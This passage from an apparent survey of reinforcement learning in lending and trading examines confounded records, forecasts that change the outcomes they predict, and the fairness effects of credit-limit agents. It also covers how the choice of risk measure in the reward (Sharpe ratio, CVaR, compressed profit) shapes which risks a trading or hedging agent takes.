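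Hidden influences are harder to guard against in sequences of decisions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show that a weak hidden influence can build up into an enormous bias. In a version of their example adapted to card limits, half of customers will turn out well and half badly, whatever their limits. Each month, officers raise limits for 52.3% of the good customers and 47.7% of the bad ones, a Γ of only 1.2. After one month, 52% of the customers who got a raise are good. After 24 months, 90% of those who got a raise every month are good. An agent could easily learn to treat constant raises as the cause of good outcomes.

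Namkoong and colleagues therefore concentrate on cases in which a hidden factor affects only one decision in the sequence. This might be true of a lender if an officer set each customer's first credit limit after an interview, and software then made every later change using only recorded facts. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, their bounds identified the better policy up to a Γ of 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a cruder bound.

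All of these methods require someone to choose Γ, because it can't be estimated from the records. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking experts. A lender would ask its loan officers what they used to notice about customers and how much it affected their decisions.

Sometimes the lender has a rough measurement of the hidden factor, such as notes from an interview. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the use of such a measurement in simulated pricing, where the best price depended on customers' hidden sensitivity to price. An agent that used a noisy measurement of that sensitivity kept earning high rewards as confounding grew stronger, while a standard agent got worse.

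Replacing officers with a fixed formula that uses only recorded facts keeps private knowledge out of decisions, but it violates the overlap condition mentioned earlier, because customers with the same recorded facts always get the same action. Anyone training an agent on automatically set interest rates needs to check for this lack of overlap. *From Rules to Rewards* (2025) trained conservative Q-learning and two other offline methods on rates from Aave, a cryptocurrency lending platform, using about four years of daily data.

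### Settling the question with a trial

Records alone can't show whether officers acted on something they didn't write down, or what would have followed from an action that nobody took. An experiment can answer both questions, and a single experiment may be enough to test many policies. *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proposes that an insurer set prices at random for one period and then use the results to evaluate any number of pricing strategies.

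*Multi-Treatment-DML* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies personal loans at the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, which set credit limits, interest rates and repayment periods partly according to how creditworthy customers seemed. The method predicts both the offer and the outcome from a customer's recorded details, then measures how departures from the predicted offer relate to departures from the predicted outcome. This adjusts for recorded differences between customers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded creditworthiness may have influenced the offers, but the method assumes that it had no further effect once the recorded details are taken into account.

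Zhao and colleagues also force the model to predict that a higher limit never reduces risk. In the example of the 200 customers, that rule would exclude the false 11-point benefit of a raise, but the model could still estimate an effect of zero instead of the true 5 points. They take the steady rise in predicted risk with higher limits as a sign that they have removed the bias, but this is weak evidence because the model's equations allow only a straight line that doesn't slope downwards.

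The live tests are more persuasive because they measured what each strategy earned, so they don't rely on the assumption about hidden factors. Didi used the model to choose offers for real customers, aiming for the highest value over three months, and earned 10% more cumulative profit than with its previous strategy. This result can't confirm the model's risk estimates, however, since a policy based on biased estimates can still beat the one it replaces.

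## Decisions that change the borrower

In the example of the 200 cardholders, a raise added 5 percentage points to any customer's chance of default. The lender couldn't see this because of confounding, and a trial with random raises would have revealed it. But the trial wouldn't have removed the increase, because the lender's own decision caused it. An agent that treats default risk as a fixed fact about each person will misjudge its policy even if its records are complete and unbiased.

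A higher card limit can lead someone to borrow more. A refused applicant can't build the record of repayments that might have earned approval next time. Applicants may also adapt to the lender's rule. Paying off a card for good makes them safer borrowers, but some may pay it off for only a month to pass a check, which makes them look safer without being safer.

The evidence is clearest for debt. *More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) uses regulatory data covering over 70% of the US card market. After a bank raises a customer's limit, the share of the limit carried as debt drops, then returns to its old level within about six months. Because the limit is now higher, the customer's debt has grown by about 30% of the increase. Banks chose who got these increases, so confounding may affect the figure. But Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Aydin at a large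 Turkish bank, in which each extra lira of credit limit added 0.11 lira of borrowing in the first three months.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose a lender charges a group more interest when it forecasts more defaults, and the higher rate makes repayment harder, so that

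actual default rate = 8% + half of the forecast

The lender first forecasts a default rate of 8%, but the actual rate is 12%. It retrains its model and forecasts 12%, but the rate rises to 14%. After several more rounds, the forecast and the actual rate both settle at 16%, and retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability.

A stable forecast need not be a good one. Write D(θ) for the data that arise when the lender uses model θ. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the two definitions as

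stable: θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

optimal: θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

where the risk is the model's average error on the data. A stable model beats its rivals on the data it has produced itself. An optimal model beats them when each rival faces the data that it would produce.

In the example, a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, and error is the squared difference between the outcome and the forecast. At the stable forecast of 16%, the average error is 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134. If the lender forecast 0% and charged its lowest rate, 8% would default and the average error would be 0.08. The 0% forecast is wrong, but it has a smaller error because it leads to fewer defaults. A lender that checked only whether forecasts matched results would prefer the 16% forecast.

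Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining reaches a stable point with nearly the smallest possible error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that without such conditions, a stable point can be arbitrarily bad, and methods for finding one can even settle on the worst model available. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm converges to stability if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so ordinary learning can also lead to such a point. These results assume little about why people respond as they do. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), performative prediction assumes that the response is smooth, whereas other models of adapting applicants start from what the applicants want.

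A reinforcement learning agent has an advantage over a forecaster because it values each action by its consequences. If raising a borrower's card limit leads to debt and then default, the losses should eventually lower the value the agent assigns to raising limits. But those losses have to appear in the data it learns from. The two card-limit agents described earlier learned from simulated customers, so they could learn only about harms that their designers had put into the simulation.

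### Rappi's simulated customers

The Rappi agent's reward is the difference that a raise makes to a customer's expected three-month profit, which Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues calculate as

3 × i × B(a) × (1 − p) − p × LGD × [B₀ + f × (L(a) − B₀)]

Here i is the monthly interest rate, B(a) is the predicted average balance after action a (raise or leave alone), p is the probability of default and LGD is the loss given default. B₀ is the current balance, L(a) is the limit after the action, and f is the share of unused credit that a customer draws before defaulting.

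To predict B(a), the researchers trained models on data from 12,258 customers, which included 3,290 limit increases. One model sorted customers into those who would carry no debt, a small balance or a larger one, and others predicted the amount. The typical error was $132, which is half the error from guessing the average but still large compared with the effect of a modest limit increase. The company had also chosen who got the increases, so the predicted effect may be confounded.

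The agent trained on data from 11,101 customers and earned more in simulation than seven simpler policies, including raising everyone's limit, raising nobody's, choosing at random, choosing by credit score and imitating the company's past decisions. It raised the limits of 19% of customers and rarely chose anyone with two recent late payments. It favoured people who used 20% to 40% of their limit, people on higher interest rates and people who paid almost their whole bill each month. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that it favoured the last group because some of them could be expected to spend more and start paying interest.

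The researchers assume that raising the limit doesn't change default risk. They calculate p before the decision and use the same figure with and without the increase. Take the customer from earlier, who owes 400 on a limit of 1,000 and has a p of 5%, with f at one half and a loss given default of 60%. Suppose that raising the limit to 1,200 adds 60 of debt at 4% a month. The extra interest is worth 6.84 over three months and the expected loss rises by 3, so the reward is 3.84. If the raise also lifted p to 7%, the lender would be 6.86 worse off than without the raise. A rise in p of only about 0.7 percentage points would wipe out the gain.

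A later proposal, *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Causal Learning* (2024), estimates the causal effect of each size of increase on each customer, compared with leaving the limit unchanged.

### Advanzia's simulated customers

Bousoulas and Grassitelli modelled their 1,000 customers on German cardholders with weak or middling credit, 10% to 15% of whom eventually default. Limits start between €100 and €500 and can rise to €10,000 over the 24 months. Each customer's expected profit in a month is

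limit × usage × [(1 − p) × interest rate − p × (1 − recovery rate)]

and the double Q-learning agent trains on a compressed version of the total, which shrinks very large gains and losses. The formulas for customers' behaviour, with the suggested settings, are

usage = 0.4 × √(limit / 10,000) × (1 + 0.3p²) + random noise

recovery rate = 1 − log(limit + 1) / 20

A low-risk customer with a limit of €500 therefore owes about €45. At €8,400, roughly the average limit under the double Q-learning agent after two years, the same customer owes about €3,080. The debt grows by 38% of the increase in the limit, not far from the 30% in the US data. With natural logarithms, the share of the debt that the bank recovers after a default falls from 69% to 55%. So the agent can learn that higher limits create more debt and make each default more expensive.

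The agent can't learn that raising credit limits causes defaults, because each customer's probability of default follows a preset curve that peaks at 25% in the fourth month under every policy. Even a nearly seventyfold increase in debt doesn't make a customer more likely to default. Once the early peak has passed, the simulation gives little reason to stop raising limits. The conventional optimiser raised them to the €10,000 cap, and the actor–critic agent raised them to an average of about €8,800. Because no action lowers a limit, a bank using this design could not reverse a mistaken increase.

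Bousoulas and Grassitelli conclude that limit policy affects profit more than the details of the default model do. Their simulation can't test this fairly because it rules out one of the main ways the two could interact. They kept the default model separate from the software that sets limits because this makes the model easier for the bank's risk staff to check. A bank could keep them separate and still give the default model the proposed limit as an input.

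Their headline result also needs correcting. The paper's conclusion and the accompanying slides, *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions* (Bousoulas and Grassitelli, 2025), put the best agent's profit at over €380,000, more than 85% of the optimum. In the paper's profit table, the source of the earlier totals, double Q-learning earned 76% of the optimiser's profit and actor–critic earned 68%. The 85% figure matches only the actor–critic agent's monthly profit after its limits had settled.

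Neither study shows that its agent would harm real borrowers or lose a real lender money. Rerunning the simulations with a p that rises with the limit would show how strong the effect must be to change the best policy. If a small effect is enough, as in the Rappi example, the lender needs a trial on real customers to measure it.

### Fairness rules that play out over time

Fairness researchers have paid more attention to how a loan affects the borrower. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a borrower's credit score as rising after repayment and falling after default. A lending rule causes "active harm" if it lowers a group's average score.

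Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 30 have a 10% chance of default and 70 have a 60% chance. On the terms of the loan of 1,000, a lender seeking profit lends only to the 30, and the group's average score rises by 15.75 points. Demographic parity would require the lender to approve the same share of every group. If a much larger group has an approval rate of 60%, the cheapest way to comply is to make 30 more loans in the disadvantaged group. Each of these lowers the borrower's expected score by 60 points, so the group's average falls by 2.25 points overall instead of rising.

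Another rule, equality of opportunity, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group's members who would repay. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise scores, lower them or leave them unchanged, and that neither is always better. Equality of opportunity can even give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than profit-seeking would. Both rules are more likely to help when the lender underestimates that group's ability to repay.

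They also prove that profit-seeking alone never causes active harm, assuming that any loan worth making for the lender also benefits the borrower on average. The example meets this assumption because borrowers' scores rise on average from loans with p up to 33%, and the lender stops at 20%. The assumption can fail if default costs the borrower enough. If repaying were worth 100 to a borrower and defaulting cost 900, a loan at p = 15% would earn the lender 37.50 and leave the borrower 50 worse off on average.

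The model covers a single round of lending, and a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues simulated many rounds with Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a set of software components for such studies, and found that one-step analyses miss some of the consequences. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) reimplemented this lending simulation and tracked how many people in each group got loans, how hard it was for them to qualify, and how many of those who would have repaid were approved. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) added to the simulation changes in borrowers' credit that are unrelated to the lender's decisions.

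*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found in a simulated bank that adding a familiar fairness rule to an agent's long-term reward doesn't necessarily produce long-term fairness, and that pursuing long-term fairness alone doesn't guarantee fair treatment along the way. The task is harder when the agent doesn't see everyone's outcomes, a problem called selective labels. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), agents with ordinary fairness corrections behaved much like an agent with none, because they couldn't address unfairness among people whose outcomes they never saw. The paper's method matched the fairness of an agent that knew every outcome, and earned a higher reward.

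*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who respond to the lender's whole record. When a group meets repeated refusals, its members gradually stop applying, and the agent gets less data that could correct its mistake. When the reward included equality of opportunity, the agent met that target early and then behaved as if the reward were profit alone. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the researchers instead penalised the gap in wealth between groups, the gap closed, nearly everyone got a loan, and the lender kept two thirds of the maximum profit.

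That result favours generous lending partly because of the simulation's assumptions. Repaying a loan makes the borrower richer, defaulting costs the borrower nothing, and each applicant's p stays fixed throughout the experiments. Lending to someone who will probably default can therefore hurt only the lender, whereas in Liu and colleagues' model it can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would. *FairSense* (2025), which presents another simulator of long-run fairness, takes its assumptions about loans from earlier studies and acknowledges that its results are only as valid as those assumptions.

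### When lasting debt is profitable

A more realistic simulator would help an agent avoid raises that lose the lender money, but it would not help a borrower whose debt is profitable for the lender.

Suppose two customers each owe 3,000 at 2% a month. One repays everything in a year and pays 404 in interest. The other pays 75 a month, and after a year has paid 699 in interest and cleared only 201 of the debt. After two years, the second customer has paid 1,344 in interest and still owes 2,544. Even if this customer were 15 percentage points more likely to default on about 2,700, and the lender lost 60% of that balance, the extra expected loss would be only 243, so before funding costs the lender would still earn far more from the second customer.

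An agent trained on profit would learn to look for such people and keep them borrowing. For a lender that wants only profit, this isn't reward hacking, and lengthening the agent's horizon would not prevent it, because the debt keeps earning interest. Card companies already run large-scale experiments on limit increases, which *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* likens to reinforcement learning. Experiments on real customers capture changes in debt and default, so they avoid the gap in the two simulators, but the companies still judge a policy by its profit.

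Credit limit increases in the United States fit this incentive. Bord and colleagues found that almost 4% of customers who carry debt from month to month receive a bank-initiated increase each quarter, compared with 2% of those who pay in full. The two groups request increases, and have those requests granted, at the same rate. Other things equal, customers whose debt is 30% to 70% of their limit are the most likely to get a bank-initiated increase. Being in that range raises the chance about as much as a credit score 60 points higher.

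Lenders have a reasonable case for raising limits without being asked. They know little about a new customer, but after some months they have seen how the person spends and pays. The average limit on cards for people with credit scores below 600 starts at $700 and reaches $2,700 after five years. A lender that couldn't raise limits later might offer some of these people nothing. Unused credit also helps people get through a job loss or an unexpected bill.

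The argument that unrequested credit limit increases can harm borrowers rests on problems of self-control. People borrow more after these increases, even when they were nowhere near their old limit. They may be giving in to temptation, but they would also borrow more if they liked to keep a fixed amount of credit in reserve. If the second explanation is right, the extra borrowing may be a sensible choice.

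*Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* weighs these effects in a model of households with and without self-control problems. Households with these problems receive most of the increases because they are more likely to carry debt. In the model, banning increases for customers who carry debt improves average welfare by the equivalent of 1.1% more consumption, though households without self-control problems lose slightly. The size of the gain depends on how common and severe self-control problems are, which the researchers inferred from totals for the card market because they couldn't observe these problems in individuals.

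Several regulators have acted on this concern. The UK bars increases for anyone who has spent 12 months in persistent debt, which means paying more in interest and fees than off the debt. The second customer above, who paid 699 in interest and repaid 201, would meet this definition. Australia has banned all bank-initiated increases since 2018. Canada, Singapore and New Zealand require the customer's consent, and the EU told its member states to introduce a similar rule by 20 November 2026. In the United States, lenders must check that a borrower can afford the payments, but the check rarely stops an increase.

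These rules restrict an agent's actions but don't change its reward, so it still gains from any profitable limit increase they allow. Under the UK rule, it could raise a limit in the eleventh month of persistent debt. The welfare model allows for some adaptation of this kind, and its version of the ban still helped after the lender adjusted its policy. Asking for consent worked about as well if customers understood their own weakness, but less well if they didn't, because they would accept increases they later regretted. Liu and colleagues suggest changing the objective so that the lender does as much as it can for a disadvantaged group while giving up no more than a set amount of profit. For card limits, that would require measuring whether more credit left a customer better off, which payment records alone can't show.

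## Risk and rare losses in the reward

An agent trained to maximize average profit treats a certain gain of 100 as equal to an even chance of gaining 10,200 or losing 10,000. Most lenders and trading desks prefer the certain gain, because a large enough loss can put them out of business. Designers therefore often include a measure of risk in the reward, and the formula they choose affects which risks the agent takes.

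A simple way to test a reward is to score a bet that gains 1,000 with probability 95% and loses 40,000 with probability 5%. Like selling insurance against a market crash, the bet usually makes money, but it loses 1,050 on average, so a sensible reward should give it a negative score.

### Profit and the Sharpe ratio

Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, write the profit of an agent that trades one asset as

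profit = μ Σ [ fₜ + Fₜ₋₁(rₜ − fₜ) − δ|Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁| ]

where μ is the size of the position, rₜ is the asset's price change, fₜ is the price change of a risk-free asset and δ is the cost of trading. F is 1 if the agent has bought the asset, −1 if it has bet against it and 0 if it has done neither. An agent with this reward would refuse the test bet. But if the chance of loss fell to 2%, the bet would gain 180 on average, and the agent would take it at any size, however ruinous the loss.

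The Sharpe ratio is the usual correction. It takes R, the percentage gain or loss on the agent's own portfolio in each period above the risk-free rate, and divides its average by its standard deviation:

S = average(R) / standard deviation(R)

The same calculation on the test bet gives −1,050 / 8,936, or −0.12. A ratio for a whole period doesn't show the agent which step helped, so Moody and Saffell use a step-by-step version, the differential Sharpe ratio. Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, write it as

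Dₜ = [ Bₜ₋₁(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁) − ½Aₜ₋₁(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁) ] / (Bₜ₋₁ − Aₜ₋₁²)^(3/2)

Here A is a moving average of the portfolio's past gains and losses, and B is a moving average of their squares. The formula measures how much the latest gain or loss raises or lowers the running Sharpe ratio.

Moody and Saffell tested the method on the US stock market from 1970 to 1994, retraining each year on the previous 20 years. Their agent had a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for a Q-learning agent and 0.34 for holding the index. Both agents avoided the heavy losses of 1974 and 1987. In a study first presented at a 2023 workshop, Sood and colleagues trained an agent to divide money among sectors of the US market. It had a higher Sharpe ratio and a smaller maximum fall from a peak than a standard optimisation method, though the test assumed no trading costs. The agent measures risk using moving averages in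 which a day's gain or loss has less than 1% of its original weight after five years, so a crash that old has little effect on the measure.

The Sharpe ratio also counts unusually large gains as risk. Suppose an agent's portfolio has gained an average of 1% a month with a standard deviation of 4%. The differential Sharpe ratio then peaks at a monthly gain of 17%, and a 40% gain scores as badly as a 6% loss. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) uses an equivalent formula, apart from a constant, and subtracts a penalty when the portfolio falls further below its previous peak. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) also tests a reward that counts only losses as risk, which removes the penalty for large gains.

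### Expected utility and conditional value at risk

Expected utility replaces each outcome with a value that rises more and more slowly as the outcome improves, and then takes the average. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Hedging*, use

u(x) = (1 − e^(−λx)) / λ

where λ sets the aversion to risk. The certain amount that the agent values as highly as a gamble X is

U(X) = −(1/λ) log E[e^(−λX)]

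With λ = 1/20,000, the test bet is as bad as a certain loss of about 4,830. Every outcome affects this score, but an agent trained on it has little reason to pursue very large gains, because a gain of 100,000 has a value of 19,865 and a gain of a million has a value of 20,000.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. If L is the loss and α the confidence level,

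CVaR_α(L) = min over v of { v + E[max(L − v, 0)] / (1 − α) }

At α = 95%, the test bet has a CVaR of 40,000. An agent that minimises CVaR would refuse it, but would ignore everything outside the worst 5%, including whether the bet usually gains 1,000 or 10,000.

Training an agent to maximize CVaR, the average return over its worst outcomes, can stop it from learning. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this problem "blindness to success". If the worst 10% of an agent's attempts all end in the same maximum loss, avoiding that loss in a few of them doesn't change the average of the worst 5%. Ordinary CVaR training also discards most of the agent's experience, including its best attempts. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every attempt but caps its return, and proves that the right cap leaves the objective unchanged.

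When an agent makes a sequence of decisions, the designer must also choose whether to measure risk at each step or over the total loss. The agent in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives utility minus a CVaR penalty at every step. The sum of these penalties is not the same as the CVaR of the total loss. If each of two periods has an independent 5% chance of losing 100, the CVaR at the 5% level is 100 in each period and the sum is 200, but the worst 5% of total losses average 105.

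*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimises the long-run CVaR of the single-step cost. That measure is the same whether bad days are scattered or come in a row, although a run of bad days is more likely to bankrupt a trading desk. *Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning in Continuous Time with Application to Dynamic Portfolio Selection* (Xie, 2025) instead applies its risk measure to the total reward.

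### Compressing the reward

Some rewards change the agent's attitude to risk by accident. Bousoulas and Grassitelli, in the Advanzia study of card limits, train their agent on

reward = tanh(profit / 2000)

where tanh is a function that is steep near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Bousoulas and Grassitelli chose it to stop extreme values from dominating the learning.

Applied to each outcome of the test bet, this formula scores a gain of 1,000 as tanh(0.5) = 0.46 and a loss of 40,000 as tanh(−20) = −1.00. The average score is

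0.95 × 0.46 − 0.05 × 1.00 ≈ +0.39

so an agent would learn to take a bet that loses 1,050 on average. A loss of 4,000 already scores −0.96, and making it ten times larger lowers the score by only 0.04. The agent would take the bet with any chance of loss up to 32%, when the true break-even point is 2.4%.

This example illustrates the formula and is not a finding about Advanzia's agent. Profit in that study is an expected value, which already includes the chance of default. Averaging the test bet's outcomes before compressing them gives a reward of tanh(−0.525) = −0.48, so an agent would correctly reject the bet. The danger arises when a designer compresses realised profits, as they would if the agent learned from actual repayments and defaults. Dividing every profit by 40,000 would keep losses in proportion to gains, but ordinary gains would then be only 0.025, and a neural network may learn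 slowly from such small numbers.

### Raising the Sharpe ratio by selling insurance

An agent rewarded on its Sharpe ratio would reject the test bet, but it can still raise its ratio by taking on the risk of rare, large losses. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) work out the highest ratio a trader can reach by trading options without any skill. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, and a put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. Selling puts therefore amounts to selling insurance against a fall in the asset's price.

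Let pᵢ be the true probability of outcome i, and p̂ᵢ the probability implied by the price of insuring against it. The highest possible Sharpe ratio S* and the gain xᵢ* in each outcome are

S*² = Σ p̂ᵢ² / pᵢ − 1

xᵢ* = x̄ + (x̄ / S*²)(1 − p̂ᵢ / pᵢ)

where x̄ is the average gain. The portfolio does worst in the outcomes where insurance is most expensive for its true probability, because the trader has sold that insurance.

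Suppose a crash has a 5% chance each year but insurance prices imply 10%, a boom has a 20% chance but prices imply 15%, and an ordinary year has a 75% chance and is priced correctly. The highest possible Sharpe ratio is 0.25, achieved by a portfolio that gains 1 in an ordinary year, gains 5 in a boom and loses 15 in a crash. A ten-year record has a 60% chance of containing no crash, in which case its Sharpe ratio would typically be about 1.1.

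Goetzmann and colleagues also calculate how simple option trades would change the Sharpe ratio of a stock index, starting from 0.631. Selling calls raises it to 0.731, and selling both calls and puts raises it to 0.743, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.748. The version with both options would gain about 5% in a year if the index didn't move, but lose about 75% if the index fell by 30%.

In 1998, Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, boasted of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry". According to a newspaper account that Goetzmann and colleagues cite, it appears to have achieved that ratio partly by selling puts on US stock indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

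A trader can also improve the ratio by changing how much they borrow. Goetzmann and colleagues show that when a trader has lost money on average so far, the best way to raise the ratio for the whole period is to borrow heavily and take large risks. An agent trained on the differential Sharpe ratio can learn to do the same. If its portfolio has lost an average of 1% a month with a standard deviation of 4%, doing nothing for a month scores 0.13, while an even chance of gaining or losing 20% scores 3.26 on average.

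### What a manipulation-proof measure requires

The same four researchers looked for a measure that resists such tricks in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). They found that gaming has a substantial effect on popular measures even when trading is expensive. The measure they propose resembles an average of power utility over the record of the portfolio's gains and losses:

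score = (1/T) Σ (1 + Rₜ)^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

where ρ sets the aversion to risk. Every gain raises this score, so a trader can't improve it by giving up the best results. Each period also counts separately, which removes the incentive to gamble after a bad run. Large losses weigh heavily. With ρ = 3, the option seller's extra loss in one 30% crash outweighs the extra gains from 150 flat years.

Maillard (2017) points out in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* that gaming a performance measure usually means taking risks that volatility doesn't reflect. The power utility score penalises those risks, but only after a loss appears in the record.

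### Market makers that speculated

A market maker can profit from the difference between its buying and selling prices, and from a rise in the price of the shares it holds. Spooner and Savani compared three rewards that treat the second source differently. Each starts from the total profit Ψ in a step, which is the gain from trading plus inventory × Δm, where Δm is the change in the market price. The table shows how each reward scores a holding of 100 shares when the price moves by 0.50 and the damping factor η is 0.6.

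| Reward | Formula | Price rises | Price falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain profit | Ψ | +50 | −50 |
| Symmetric damping | Ψ − η × inventory × Δm | +20 | −20 |
| Asymmetric damping | Ψ − max(0, η × inventory × Δm) | +20 | −50 |

If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, holding the shares has an average reward of zero under the first two rewards and −15 under asymmetric damping. Under asymmetric damping, the agent should therefore hold the shares only if it estimates at least a 71% chance of a rise.

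The researchers reconstructed trading in ten European stocks from January to August 2010, trained agents on about 120 days and tested them on 40 later days. They measured daily profit in units of 10,000 market spreads, where a spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices. For HSBC shares, the agent trained on plain profit lost an average of 12.45 units a day, with a standard deviation of 155.31. The agent trained with asymmetric damping gained an average of 13.88 units a day, with a standard deviation of 10.60. Agents switched from large holdings to small ones as the damping increased.

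Asymmetric damping reduced the variation in profit by more than 60% for all ten stocks. But average profit rose for five stocks and fell for the other five, so the evidence for steadier profits is much stronger than for larger ones. Symmetric damping made profits more variable for nine of the ten stocks, probably because it damped speculative losses in the reward as well as gains.

Later work supports penalising inventory, but no single formula for doing so. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, plain profit did much worse than the other rewards over 150 test sessions. The most profitable reward used an inventory penalty weighted at 0.2. Asymmetric damping came second but controlled inventory poorly. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* combines asymmetric damping with a separate reward for trading at good prices and a penalty that grows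 with the square of the inventory.

### Hedging agents that bet on the simulator

In deep hedging, a neural network learns from simulated prices how to offset the risk of an option that a bank has sold. Buehler and colleagues found that the network also learns to speculate if the simulated prices tend to move in one direction. US stocks had risen over the previous decade, so a simulator built from that history would make holding stocks and selling puts look profitable.

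For an agent with the exponential utility given earlier and no trading costs, the learned strategy splits exactly into two parts:

learned strategy = true hedge + speculation

The speculative part is what the agent would do if it had nothing to hedge. It depends on the drift, which is hard to estimate. If the market's annual volatility is 20%, its average annual return estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

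To remove the drift, Buehler and colleagues first train an agent with nothing to hedge, so that all its trades are speculation. They then give less weight to simulated price paths on which it does well and more to those on which it does badly. Suppose a price of 100 rises to 110 with probability 60% and falls to 90 with probability 40%. The method multiplies the probability of a rise by 0.83 and that of a fall by 1.25, so both become 50% and betting on the direction gains nothing on average.

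They tried this on 100,000 simulated 30-day paths based on the EURO STOXX 50 index. After the reweighting, the average gains on options were no larger than the cost of trading them, and a newly trained speculator's profits were centred on zero. In a second simulator, they trained two agents to hedge an option that makes a fixed payment if the price ends above a set level. The first agent trained on the original paths and the second on the reweighted ones. The second had fewer extreme results. When the researchers altered the market slightly, removing the expected drift, the first agent's results became much worse and the second's barely changed. They had chosen the alteration to hurt the first agent, so the test shows that relying on drift is fragile but doesn't show how often it would fail. If the drift is real, the second agent gives up some profit.

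The choice of reward can also limit speculation. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained agents to hedge a call option using CVaR at different confidence levels. They compared the agents with delta hedging, the standard method, which holds shares in proportion to the option's sensitivity to the share price. The simulated market was fitted to the S&P 500 and had an upward drift.

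| CVaR level | Rank correlation with delta hedging | Average extra profit per option |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.27 | 1.37 |
| 50% | −0.27 | 1.37 |
| 85% | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| 95% | 0.97 | −0.37 |

At 50% and below, the agents largely stopped hedging and speculated instead, earning high average profits but risking extreme losses. At 85% and above, they followed the standard method closely and had a slightly lower CVaR than it did. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) also found no sign of such speculation at 95%.

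François and colleagues suggest that removing drift may not be enough, because the strategy at the 50% level looked speculative but did not meet their formal definition of statistical arbitrage. But that definition depends on CVaR, while drift removal targets any strategy with a positive expected gain, which would include this one.

### Who decides how much risk is too much?

Given these results, one could object that risk-averse rewards are arbitrary. If the chance of loss in the test bet falls to 1%, the bet gains 590 on average. An agent with λ = 1/20,000 would value it at about −310 and refuse it, while one with λ = 1/40,000 would value it at about +290 and accept. The market data provide no basis for choosing between these values of λ. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a similar point about penalties for variance, whose weight "could be subjective",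 and considers a ratio more straightforward. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) leaves even more choices to the designer, because each part of its reward has a separate adjustable weight.

A reward without these settings still involves a choice about risk. Using plain profit is the same as setting λ to zero. The Sharpe ratio has no setting for risk aversion, but in the earlier example it still treats a 40% gain like a 6% loss. A designer can at least base the setting on something outside the data, such as how much the firm can lose before it has to stop trading, and check whether modest changes to it alter the policy.

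The right setting also depends on what else the firm holds. If the firm could take 1,000 independent copies of the bet with a 1% chance of loss, its chance of losing money overall would be less than one in 10,000, but the agent with λ = 1/20,000 would still refuse every one. If a single crash would make all 1,000 bets fail, the firm would have a 1% chance of losing 40 million, and refusing would be much easier to defend. An agent that scores each loan or trade separately can't distinguish these cases, so its designer needs to measure risk across the whole portfolio.

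### Losses that have not happened yet

A careful choice of reward doesn't help if the data contain no large losses. The next table shows the original test bet's scores, calculated first from its true odds and then from a record in which it always gained 1,000.

| Reward | True odds | No loss in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −1,050 | +1,000 |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.12 | Unlimited, as nothing varies |
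| Expected utility, λ = 1/20,000 | −4,830 | +1,000 |
| CVaR at 95% (lower is better) | 40,000 | −1,000 |

Under all four rewards, an agent rejects the bet if it is given the odds but accepts it if its data contain no loss. With a 5% chance of loss each month, a one-year record has a 54% chance of containing no loss. A lender or trader would need about 121 months without a loss to be 95% confident that the monthly chance of loss was below the break-even point of 2.4%.

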